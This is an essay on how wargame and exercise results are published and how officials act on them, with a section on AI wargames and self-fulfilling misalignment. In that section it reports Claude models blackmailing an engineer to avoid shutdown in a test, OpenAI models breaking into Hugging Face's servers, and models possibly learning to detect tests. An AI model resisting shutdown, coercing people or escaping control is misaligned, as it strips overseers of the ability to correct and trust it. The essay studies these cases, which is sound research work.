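The press had been reporting on the exercise for six months before HHS released its own report. The New York Times described an October 2019 draft on 19 March 2020, and the Hartford Courant obtained a document marked for internal government use. The Courant wrote that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the exercise, with officials from 15 states. According to HHS's report, its preparedness office ran the exercise and 12 states took part. The Courant's errors are minor, but reporters working from leaks can easily make larger ones, and until HHS released its report they had no official version to check against.

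### A dissenting player's account

Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and combined a computer wargame with live training by American troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, which resembled Iraq or Iran. He sent orders by courier to avoid interception, then attacked with missiles and speedboats loaded with explosives. Nineteen American ships sank in about ten minutes. The organisers refloated them and restricted what the enemy could do. Van Riper's forces could not fire on certain transport aircraft, for example, and had to leave their air defences in the open.

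Six days into the exercise, Van Riper gave up command. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that he emailed colleagues about his concerns because he did not want the organisers to issue another press release using his name to endorse a failed idea. Someone passed the email to the Army Times, which reported on 16 August that the game had been rigged. Senior officers denied this and told reporters that the exercise had validated all 11 of the concepts it tested.

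The organisers later conceded in a 752-page report that they had constrained the enemy "to the point where the end state was scripted". Zenko dates the report's release to 2010, while Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, gives 2012. For at least eight years, the public had no way to decide between a player's accusation and the Pentagon's denial. This is the strongest case here for publishing results so that others can scrutinise them, because the officers were wrong about something their own staff had written down.

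But the leak also gave the public only one side. Zenko argues that most accounts rely on Van Riper's view and leave out why the organisers intervened. Troops had left their normal training for a landing that could take place only within a 36-hour window, and they would have had no ships to land from if the fleet had stayed sunk. That was a sensible reason to refloat the ships, but not to claim afterwards that the concepts had worked. Secrecy also hurt the organisers, because an early official report could have explained why they intervened.

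Van Riper also wrote his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, dated 12 August 2002 and classified secret. Jones requested it in 2013. Five government bodies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released a partly censored version in 2024. The released copy cites three legal grounds for the cuts, which cover military plans, intelligence activities and vulnerabilities.

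The argument about exposed weaknesses is much stronger here than for Crimson Contagion, because the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and a description of how to sink a carrier group could have helped the other side. But an enemy would learn little from the rules that the organisers imposed on Van Riper, so the organisers could have published those rules and the decision to refloat the fleet while keeping the tactics secret. Van Riper told Jones that the censored version could have come out the day after he wrote it.

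Organizers of AI wargames can divide their material in the same way. Suppose a game shows that attackers could use an AI model to disable a particular power grid. Readers don't need the grid's name or the method of attack to judge the players' decisions, but they do need to know whether the facilitator overruled a move. A report on a game about an engineered virus can likewise leave out hazardous details.

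People who expose weaknesses during an exercise sometimes want the records released, although the need for candour is usually an argument for shielding participants from publication. Eligible Receiver 97 was an American exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military computer networks. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, the team's former leader has requested the records and fought for their release.

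### An open exercise and a suspected plot

Event 201 was a pandemic tabletop exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, fifteen leaders from business, government and public health played for three and a half hours before an invited audience of nearly 130, and anyone could watch online. The organisers, who included the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, named the players and published their own recommendations.

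The disease in the scenario was a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people in the organisers' model. By January 2020 people were sharing that figure as a forecast for the real outbreak, as Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* describes. Others treated the exercise as proof that somebody had planned the pandemic.

The organisers replied on 24 January in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020). They wrote that they had made no prediction, had said so at the time, and had modelled a virus unlike the real one. This answers the claim about a forecast but not the claim about a plot. Few people who believed in a plot would have changed their minds because of a statement from the suspected plotters. A better answer is that the centre had held three similar exercises before, so another in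 2019 needs no special explanation.

Keeping quiet might not have helped the organisers of Event 201. Crimson Contagion, played in the same year under restrictions, got similar treatment when its draft came out. Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020) presents a scripted outbreak as a warning in its headline. Secrecy didn't prevent the misreading, and it left fact-checkers with less to work from than they had for Event 201, whose scenario and video were public.

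Naming the players exposed them to accusations from people who believed in a plot. Players in an AI wargame face the same risk if a real incident follows soon after. Organisers could publish the scenario, the rulings and the players' occupations, but leave out the names of anyone who objects to being named. They could also put the word "fictional" beside any death toll, since people share the number without the rest of the page.

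### Publishing the rules of the game

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian et al., 2023) describes a Taiwan wargame that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran 24 times (Heath counted 22). It argues that Americans can't sensibly debate whether and how to defend Taiwan without an analysis they can examine. Classified wargames don't provide one, because the public can't see how they work.

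CSIS describes its methods as well as its results. The designers based the number of troops China could land on past invasions such as Normandy, and based other rules on weapons data. They kept the same rules for every run, played the scenario they considered most likely three times, and then varied their assumptions. A critic who thinks they overrated American submarines can say which rule is wrong and how correcting it would change the results. The designers also state that modelling an invasion doesn't make it probable.

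The report describes weaknesses openly. For example, it finds that 90 per cent of aircraft losses happened on the ground, and recommends stronger shelters in Japan and Guam. It could include these details because it relied on open sources, which China can read too. But secret capabilities might change the results, and readers can't know by how much. A government that runs a classified game could reduce this problem by saying whether its results broadly agree with those of the public game.

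The argument is at least as strong for AI, because the public and its representatives are deciding how to regulate it, and some of them cite wargames. A wargame's rules for how a superintelligent AI behaves come mostly from the designers' beliefs, so readers also need to see those beliefs before they can decide whether to accept a result.

Even well-documented reports are hard to compare when scattered across many websites. In 2023 the Hoover Institution said it wanted to create an open-source archive of wargames, as part of an effort to make them more useful for policy. An archive of AI wargames would help most if it included dull runs as well as dramatic ones, with the scenario, rulings and players' decisions for each. Researchers could then check whether a result that RAND reports also appears in games written by people with different views. Non-attribution wouldn't be much of an obstacle,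 because an archive can record that a former official chose to strike without naming them.

### When AI models learn from the reports

A published after-action report about a rogue AI may end up in the training data of language models, a concern that pandemic planners never had. These models learn from vast amounts of public text, including stories and research about AIs that deceive people or escape. If they learn from such text that AIs usually behave badly, they may be more inclined to behave badly themselves. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

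*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs misbehaving in one case and resisting the temptation to misbehave in the other. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, some inspired by *AI 2027*, that offered an AI assistant a good and a bad course of action. The table shows how often each version chose the bad one.

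| Training text | Questions the artificial documents covered (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding stories of misbehaviour raised the rate by six points on the questions those stories covered and did not raise it on the others. The added text came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is equivalent to 550,000 wargame reports of 10,000 tokens each. One more account of a rogue AI is therefore very unlikely to matter by itself.

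The whole body of writing about AI may matter more, because removing it lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points. But the filter took out over 9 per cent of the text, including neutral discussion of AI, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing stories about bad behaviour. Adding good examples worked better than removing text, and developers can add them without asking anyone to stop publishing.

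Commercial models also go through further training to make them helpful and safe. After a basic version of this training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. Oddly, the model given bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

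OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs, another on the same number about well-behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems but received no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the third. When the copies carried out multi-step tasks as agents, their averages did not differ significantly.

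This result is reassuring about published stories of bad AI, though it covers only one set of documents. The researchers suggest that training on text about any kind of misbehaviour may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. They also warn that the models might only have become better at detecting tests.

Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. In a fictional test published in 2025, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that the safety training had gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from sources such as science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it is still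 a hypothesis that other stories caused the blackmail.

Some of the press reported the hypothesis as fact. Leistner (2026) stated it without qualification in the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Silicon Canals (2026) made the same mistake and published a correction in October.

Much smaller amounts of training data can have an effect when developers use them late in training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories. In 100 of them, a helpful person responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users, compared with 0.3 per cent without the extra training. It gave none to polite users.

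All the characters in *Story Imprinting* were human, so removing stories about rogue AIs from the training text wouldn't remove the effect. The model also copied characters more often when they resembled a helpful assistant. A wargame report about a trusted assistant that betrays its users might therefore influence a model more than one about a robot army, but nobody has tested this. The experiment gave the model extra training on stories the researchers had chosen, whereas a report on a public website would normally be a tiny part of a much larger collection of training text.

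Publication also makes a test harder to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training came before the blackmail scenario was public, so that the models could not have learned about it. AI-played games have the same problem, since a future model trained on Payne's published results may draw on them in a rerun. Organisers who plan to reuse a scenario can publish it and write a new version for the next test, or withhold some of the instructions until they have finished testing.

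Withholding the findings themselves would do more harm, because officials and the public cannot learn from results they never hear about. A member of Anthropic's team, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. The experiments so far suggest that publishing one report does almost no harm, and that developers can offset much of the combined harm from all published reports.

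### Rules and habits

Some rules about releasing results are written down. Britain and the United States have freedom of information laws, which exempt matters such as policy still under discussion. An American executive order lets people request a review of classified documents, which is how Jones obtained Van Riper's report. Individual organisers also set terms, such as Hoover's promise of non-attribution and HHS's handling instructions.

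Other decisions about publication mostly follow habit. The British government told Parliament that it "does not routinely publish reports on exercises", which is a practice, not a legal duty. Think tanks usually publish their results, and companies usually don't. Organisers of public games usually add that they are not making a prediction. They all choose how much to reveal about their methods.

There appears to be no code specifically for publishing or withholding the results of AI exercises. Existing laws cover them only when a public body holds the record. Someone who wants the US Army's report on its AI tabletop exercise can request it, and can appeal if the Army refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to comply with such a request, so the public may learn about a company's exercise only if the company chooses to talk, someone leaks it, or a government agency took part and kept its own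 notes.

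## How reporting affects what officials do

Organisers of wargames often measure success by how many people they reach. Girven, for instance, counts the runs and player hours in RAND's AGI series and describes them as a growing base of evidence. These figures measure attendance, which can be high without any policy uptake, meaning traceable use of an exercise's findings in a plan, budget, rule or decision.

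Attention and changed opinions don't count as uptake. Suppose a minister plays a game about a rogue AI, tells a newspaper that it was frightening, and worries about AI from then on. If the ministry's plans don't change at all, there has been no uptake. The new opinion could still affect a decision the minister makes years later, but by then nobody may remember that it came from the game.

The best evidence that officials used a wargame's findings is an official document that names the exercise and the finding. Drafts from before and after the exercise also help, if the later one adds something the players asked for. But officials like to cite evidence for things they already wanted to do, so a citation alone doesn't show that the finding changed a decision. Showing that also requires some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

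### How findings reach officials

Officials who play in a wargame can act on its findings at work without waiting for a report. However, this leaves little record of how the game influenced them, and they may remember the plot better than the lessons. In a private briefing, the sponsor can ask how a result came about, and the analysts can discuss weaknesses they wouldn't publish, but outsiders can't tell what the sponsor heard or whether it led to any action.

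A public report reaches people who weren't invited to the wargame, such as members of parliament, who can ask a minister what the government is doing about the problem. Press coverage adds pressure, because a spokesperson who can ignore a think tank has to give reporters some kind of answer. Officials can also use the findings much later, when they need material for a new plan. Even if everyone who played has changed jobs by then, the findings are still useful as long as someone who wasn't there can understand the written record.

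### CISA's playbook

The clearest case of officials acting on an AI exercise is the playbook that followed CISA's four-hour session in June 2024. CISA did not disclose the scenario, but it announced the exercise's aims. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, participants were to look for ways to share information about AI incidents, assess their procedures, and find improvements to their response plans.

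They also needed a common vocabulary. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that an "incident" could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system that the AI had created. He said part of the work was to establish shared terms with companies new to the field. A discussion can achieve this modest goal in an afternoon, whether or not the scenario is realistic.

CISA then held a second exercise. On its web page about both sessions, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA promises to put the lessons into a playbook on working together during AI security incidents. The playbook came out in January 2025. In the announcement, CISA credits about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises and says the scenarios "helped refine the playbook". This meets the definition of uptake because the agency responsible for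 the playbook says publicly that it used the exercises.

The exercises did not cause CISA to write a playbook, though. When Axios covered the first session, the agency already expected to publish one by the end of the year, and CyberScoop described the session as part of the playbook's development. CISA had planned the second exercise as a test of it. The exercises may well have changed its contents, but finding out would require comparing the published text with a draft from before June 2024 and matching the differences to what participants said. Secrecy about the scenario makes this very hard for anyone outside the agency.

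The plan for a playbook predated the exercise, which weakens the case that the exercise mattered. But the plan probably made the exercise more useful, because someone at CISA already had the job of writing its lessons into the playbook by a deadline.

The Virginia Fusion Center, a state office that shares information about threats, told its readers about the new playbook in a bulletin titled *CISA Launches Playbook To Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. It wrote that the exercises' results and the participants' feedback had created the playbook's "foundation", a stronger claim than CISA's own "helped refine". Sharing the playbook doesn't count as using it, so a Virginia company that read the bulletin would still have to change its own procedures before there was a further use to count.

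### Priorities without an owner

The European exercises had an advantage over CISA's because the players were senior officials playing the cabinet. Shamir and colleagues list six priorities that these officials identified. The officials wanted agreed thresholds for a national crisis, a review of how exposed critical systems are to AI-enabled attacks, and independent experts who can evaluate a model's risks. They also wanted specific advice for the organisations most at risk, international arrangements that can start quickly, and a reliable flow of information from AI developers.

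These recommendations are for governments, but the published summary doesn't assign any of them to a ministry or agency. It also records no commitment by Germany, the Netherlands or France. The report came out five months ago, in July 2026, so it is early to expect a new budget line or a revised national plan.

If one of the three countries sets up a body to evaluate AI models, that alone won't prove that the exercise led to it. The British AI Security Institute, which helped develop the sessions, already evaluates models, and a government that admires its work might have copied it without the exercise. The crisis threshold would be easier to trace. If a ministry adopted a definition close to one its own officials had drafted during or after the session, the exercise would be a likely source.

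One priority in the summary is to use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information out of developers. This is in tension with the scenario the officials had just played. There, the state had publicly funded the company behind the dangerous model, and ministers were reluctant to act against it because they would be admitting their own failure. Funding can still give governments leverage if they write the conditions into a contract before they pay. A briefing that recommended "use public funding as leverage" without that detail could lead a minister into the same position the officials found so difficult.

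Canada's government was more directly involved in its exercise. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of scenarios in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe about 30 participants, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The participants considered five possible states of AI in 2030, from a stall in progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The event seems to have been more a planning workshop than a wargame.

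The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the full range of futures, including human-level or superhuman AI within five years. The organisers had picked the scenarios because they illustrated neglected risks, so a day spent discussing them was very likely to end with a call to prepare for those risks. The executive summary draws on background literature as well as the discussion, and readers can't tell how much of the main finding came from the participants.

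It does attribute a list of further proposals to the participants. A single government could carry out some of them, such as finding the areas where officials should limit the use of AI. Canada couldn't achieve others alone, such as the proposal that no one should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that countries in Canada's position lay the foundations for an agreement that the leading AI powers could join later.

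The recommendations are addressed to "governments", and the executive summary names no Canadian plan or budget that used the results. The Privy Council Office's role as co-host isn't evidence that it agreed with the recommendations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota state that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of participants or their organisations. This disclaimer is normal, but it also means that no official has to answer for the proposals.

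### RAND's Baltic games and NATO's troops

RAND's wargames about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states have a long enough record to show how a game might influence a large and expensive decision, unlike any of these AI exercises. RAND started them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In every game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 60 hours, and sometimes within 36. RAND called the findings "unambiguous" and recommended a defence of about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured. In July 2016, NATO agreed to station four multinational battalions in the Baltic states and Poland.

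In *Preparing for War*, Regnier follows the result from one audience to the next. RAND first briefed the Pentagon, then played the game with American commands in Europe and with NATO allies, and briefed NATO's staff. The secretary general sent the report to every member state's ambassador. The 16-page report gave the findings and the recommended force on its first page, and it became one of RAND's most downloaded. Journalists raised the problem with the secretary general at several press conferences. At a congressional hearing, a speaker from the House Armed Services Committee brought up the 60 hours and the seven brigades, and asked how to meet RAND's recommendations.

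The game's results were reported to officials through all the channels, and their influence on the debate is well documented. Their influence on the decision is much less clear, and Regnier calls a direct link "particularly elusive".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Lithuania's security strategy calls NATO and American troops a key guarantee |
| 2014 | Poland asks for 10,000 permanently stationed troops |
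| Summer 2014 to spring 2015 | RAND runs the series of games described in its report |
| May 2015 | The Czech general Petr Pavel warns that Russia could take the Baltic states in 48 hours |
| February 2016 | RAND publishes the report, and Congress discusses it |
| July 2016 | NATO agrees to send four battalions |
| March 2017 | Congressional staff play the game |

The countries that wanted troops had been asking for them before RAND ran its wargame. Latvia's defence minister said that NATO already knew about the weakness the game exposed. France's ambassador to NATO described the decision as a compromise between the Baltic states' requests and the risk of provoking Russia. The size of the deployment fits a compromise better than it fits RAND's advice. A brigade usually has at least three combat battalions, so NATO sent less than a fifth of the force RAND recommended.

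Some of the attention also came too late to affect NATO's decision on the deployment. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe, hosted the session for congressional staff eight months after that decision, though the session may have affected later votes on funding the deployment. Even Pavel's warning is uncertain evidence of the games' influence. His figure of 48 hours falls between RAND's fastest and slowest results but matches neither, so he could have heard about the games or seen another estimate.

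The most likely explanation is that the games helped people who already wanted a troop deployment argue for it. "Sixty hours" is easy to remember and hard for a minister to dismiss in an interview. Regnier goes further and argues that the games made a military deployment look like the only reasonable response. Players could not negotiate, threaten Russia elsewhere or use nuclear weapons, so the only remedy the games allowed for was more troops in the region. This criticism is convincing, even though RAND's assumption of a slow Russian advance somewhat favored NATO.

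Regnier's claim about influence is harder to test. Regnier counts both belief and doubt as influence, so it is difficult to imagine evidence against the claim. It covers officials who repeated the result because the game had persuaded them, officials who repeated it because it suited them, and even sceptics who kept the discussion on RAND's terms. General Philip Breedlove, NATO's top commander, told Congress that a study's findings are "tied a lot to how you've been given the problem". Regnier still treats Breedlove as part of the game's influence, partly because Breedlove cited the game three years later in a report calling for stronger deterrence.

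RAND's experts described the remedy more cautiously than the danger. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016), a reply to a critic, said the games "suggest" that a permanent armoured force of several brigades would probably be sufficient. The "unambiguous" finding was that NATO would lose with the forces it had. Someone who read only the first page of the report on the games could easily have given both claims the same confidence.

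### Dark Winter and the SIGMA games

Timing makes it hard to judge the influence of another famous exercise, Dark Winter, held in June 2001. A group made up mostly of former senior American officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack in which the country ran short of vaccine. That November, the government ordered enough vaccine to have a dose for every American.

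It is unclear how much Dark Winter contributed to the larger order. The government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the larger order. Those attacks would have given officials strong reasons to prepare for bioterrorism even without the exercise. Dark Winter may have influenced which disease they prepared for, since its organisers briefed senior officials that autumn and could describe a smallpox attack in detail. Officials are much more likely to act on a finding if it is available when an emergency makes them look for one than if it arrives in a quiet year.

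The SIGMA games show that reaching senior officials doesn't guarantee that a wargame's results will change policy. In 1964, American officials and military officers played out what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the war in the South. The games suggested that bombing would not work. Senior officials took part, including the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, but sustained bombing began in March 1965. Knowledge at Wharton's story of a Vietnam role-play whose result the administration ignored appears to be about these games.

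The officials may have understood the warning but decided that letting South Vietnam collapse was worse. If so, they weighed the finding and rejected it, perhaps mistakenly, rather than ignoring it. A historian can tell the difference only if someone recorded at the time why the government set the result aside.

### Which reporting choices help

No experiment appears to have compared what officials do when they receive the same findings in different forms, so most advice on how to report a wargame comes from practitioners' experience. The cases above are consistent with some of this advice, but each could be explained in several ways, and the famous games are famous partly because they seemed to have consequences.

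The most widely shared advice is to name an owner for each action. The Homeland Security manual tells organisers to assign every corrective action to an organisation and set a completion date. CISA's playbook fits this advice because one agency ran the exercise and owned the plan. The European and Canadian recommendations lack an owner, which makes it harder for a parliament or a journalist to ask about progress. Naming an owner also forces the report's writers to check that the job is possible. For example, "The interior ministry should define a national AI crisis by next June" is a task a ministry can carry out, unlike "governments should prepare".

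The official responsible for an action also needs to know what it costs. RAND argued that its proposed Baltic force would not be cheap but was "not unaffordable", especially compared with losing a war. That helps a government decide whether to accept the full proposal. But NATO wanted a much smaller force, and officials in that position need to know what each cheaper option would achieve. RAND could have run the games with four battalions and reported how long they held out, or explained why so small a force might deter Russia even if it couldn't stop an attack. An AI wargame report could likewise give the cost and likely effect of a few evaluators, a full laboratory, and an arrangement to borrow experts from an ally.

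Regnier offers some evidence on how specific a recommendation should be. Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, held a two-day Baltic exercise with 50 high-ranking officials and reached results similar to RAND's. It offered insights more than strict recommendations, and Regnier found no sign that NATO circles used it afterwards. RAND had called for seven brigades, a demand that people could repeat. But RAND was not alone in recommending specific forces, as Breaking Defense covered a closed-door Baltic wargame whose report asked for two armoured brigades. RAND's repeated runs, many briefings and memorable number of hours may also help explain the attention it received. Even if a precise demand does attract more attention, that doesn't show the demand is correct.

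Recording dissent could instead give a minister who wants to do nothing a reason not to act. It is still worth including, because readers can then see which assumption to check. In RAND's Two Moonshots games, for example, players who feared China most recommended different policies from those who feared AI most. An official who knows this can ask which fear is better supported by evidence.

The cases better support timing as an influence on officials, although they can't separate it from luck. RAND published its Baltic report five months before a summit where NATO had a decision to make. Dark Winter came shortly before events that made its subject urgent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop, and warned that AGI might be as little as one or two years away. By that estimate, much of the time to prepare could have passed before most officials saw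 the recommendations. Organisers in that position could send officials a two-page list within weeks and publish the full account later.

In *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, Valentine (2026) thinks that wargames are useful when they inform decisions people are making now. In 2024, two AI safety researchers published advice on what a company should do when it catches its AI trying to escape. In August 2026, they helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Valentine doubts that their earlier analysis was of any use, because investigators have direct evidence once an incident happens, and advice such as "question the model" or "check the old logs" is obvious.

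This is a good argument against filling an after-action report with instructions for a future emergency, but it works less well against recommending preparations that take months. Investigators can think of checking the logs during the emergency, but nobody can pass a law giving them access or persuade China to staff a hotline in that time. Romans, the CISA official, said that the June 2024 exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to call, which would also be hard to do during an attack. Report writers could apply Valentine's objection by moving to an appendix any recommendation that a competent person could carry out once the crisis had begun.

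Organisers can learn whether a report changed what officials did only by following up. After Exercise Cygnus, British ministers said they had acted on every recommendation, although internal advice described some of the work as postponed. Organisers could avoid such disputes by publishing a short table a year later, showing whether the owner of each recommendation had completed, changed or refused it. Including the reason for each refusal would show whether the owner had considered the finding.

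Organisers can also check their own games against later events. For *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Gentile, Jackson and colleagues held internal discussions in mid-2022 about the opening months of the war. Everyone involved had helped to design and run RAND's games about Russia over the previous eight years, so they knew the games better than any outsider. Because they were reviewing their own work, an independent review would also be useful. The Hugging Face incident gave AI wargamers a similar opportunity. They could compare the reactions of OpenAI and the government with what players did in games about escaped AI, while those involved still remember.

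### When a game has too much influence

Officials can also act on a bad result, so it isn't always better for them to make more use of wargame results. Matlin argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument that others can check, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin thinks that, until such a case exists, the proper use of open-ended wargames is to look for failures in AI systems that might influence real decisions.

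Matlin identifies five ways in which these games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation-through-adjudication and failure of strategic imagination. Decision laundering is the most closely connected to reporting. For example, a defence minister might already want a new missile when the ministry commissions a game between language models. If the side with the missile wins, the minister can announce that an AI simulation supports the purchase, which makes the minister's preference look like an independent finding.

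Someone could arrange such a result without breaking any rules. The AI players in League and Dawson's game avoided war until the designers told one side to settle the border dispute on its own terms. A sponsor could ask for that instruction to get an alarming result, or leave it out to get a calm one, and still describe the game truthfully. To notice the problem, a reader would have to see the instructions, and preferably a run without them.

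Adjudication opacity is a risk whenever a model decides whether moves succeed and nobody can see why. In Epstein's experiment, a model that ruled freely sometimes reversed its own outcomes. If an official cites a game decided by one such ruling, the policy may rest on an outcome that the model would have reversed an hour later. Escalation-through-adjudication would be worse, because the referee would turn a limited move into a larger attack and the other side would respond to that attack. The final report might then attribute the war to the players' decisions instead of the referee's ruling.

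Role collapse could happen if a model playing a ruthless foreign leader slipped back into the manner of a helpful assistant. The report would then describe a surprisingly reasonable adversary. A failure of strategic imagination is the hardest to spot, because the evidence is what the models did not try. If they try only strategies that are common in published writing, officials may conclude that no others exist and leave themselves open to an enemy who has thought of one.

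Matlin adds that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can't establish safety in these settings. Wargames can't either. They can expose a fault, such as an AI adviser recommending a reckless strike, but an adviser that behaves well in fifty games may still fail in the next one, where the scenario is different. A good record in wargames can therefore be only part of a safety case.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published two years before Matlin's paper, makes a serious case for using these tools more widely. It describes traditional wargames as costly and opaque, and argues that foreign policy would benefit from more varied ideas and debate if academics, civil servants and interested citizens could run their own with AI. Wider use would also bring in new perspectives, because a small number of organisations that worry about the same dangers write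 most AI wargame scenarios. A sceptic could build a rival version of Robot Insurgency in a weekend. But cheap games that use the same model may all share its mistakes, and people could mistake agreement among a hundred of them for independent confirmation.

The best reply to Matlin is that games between people rarely have a safety case either. Officials treated RAND's Baltic games as a scientific study, although the rules allowed only a military answer. Human referees don't always explain their decisions, and a minister can use a game played by retired generals to lend authority to a decision already made. Games with AI are easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can save every instruction and ruling, then replay a turn with a different referee, as Epstein did. Sixteen officials can't replay a game without remembering the first one.

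That reply is a better argument for raising the standards for human games than for lowering them for AI games. It also doesn't answer Panda and Reddie's objection in War on the Rocks that games between models reveal little about people. A complete audit could show that a model played by the rules and that the referee was consistent, but the model's choices still wouldn't be evidence of what a president would do.

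Matlin's standard seems right when a model's moves or rulings produce a finding that someone wants to use as a reason for a major decision. It is too strict if "inform" covers every influence. A civil servant might read about an AI-played game and think of a good question to ask the navy, and that question should not need a safety case. When a model only summarises a discussion between people, checking the summary against a recording is probably enough. A total ban could also encourage officials to hide where their ideas came from, and then nobody could trace the games' influence.
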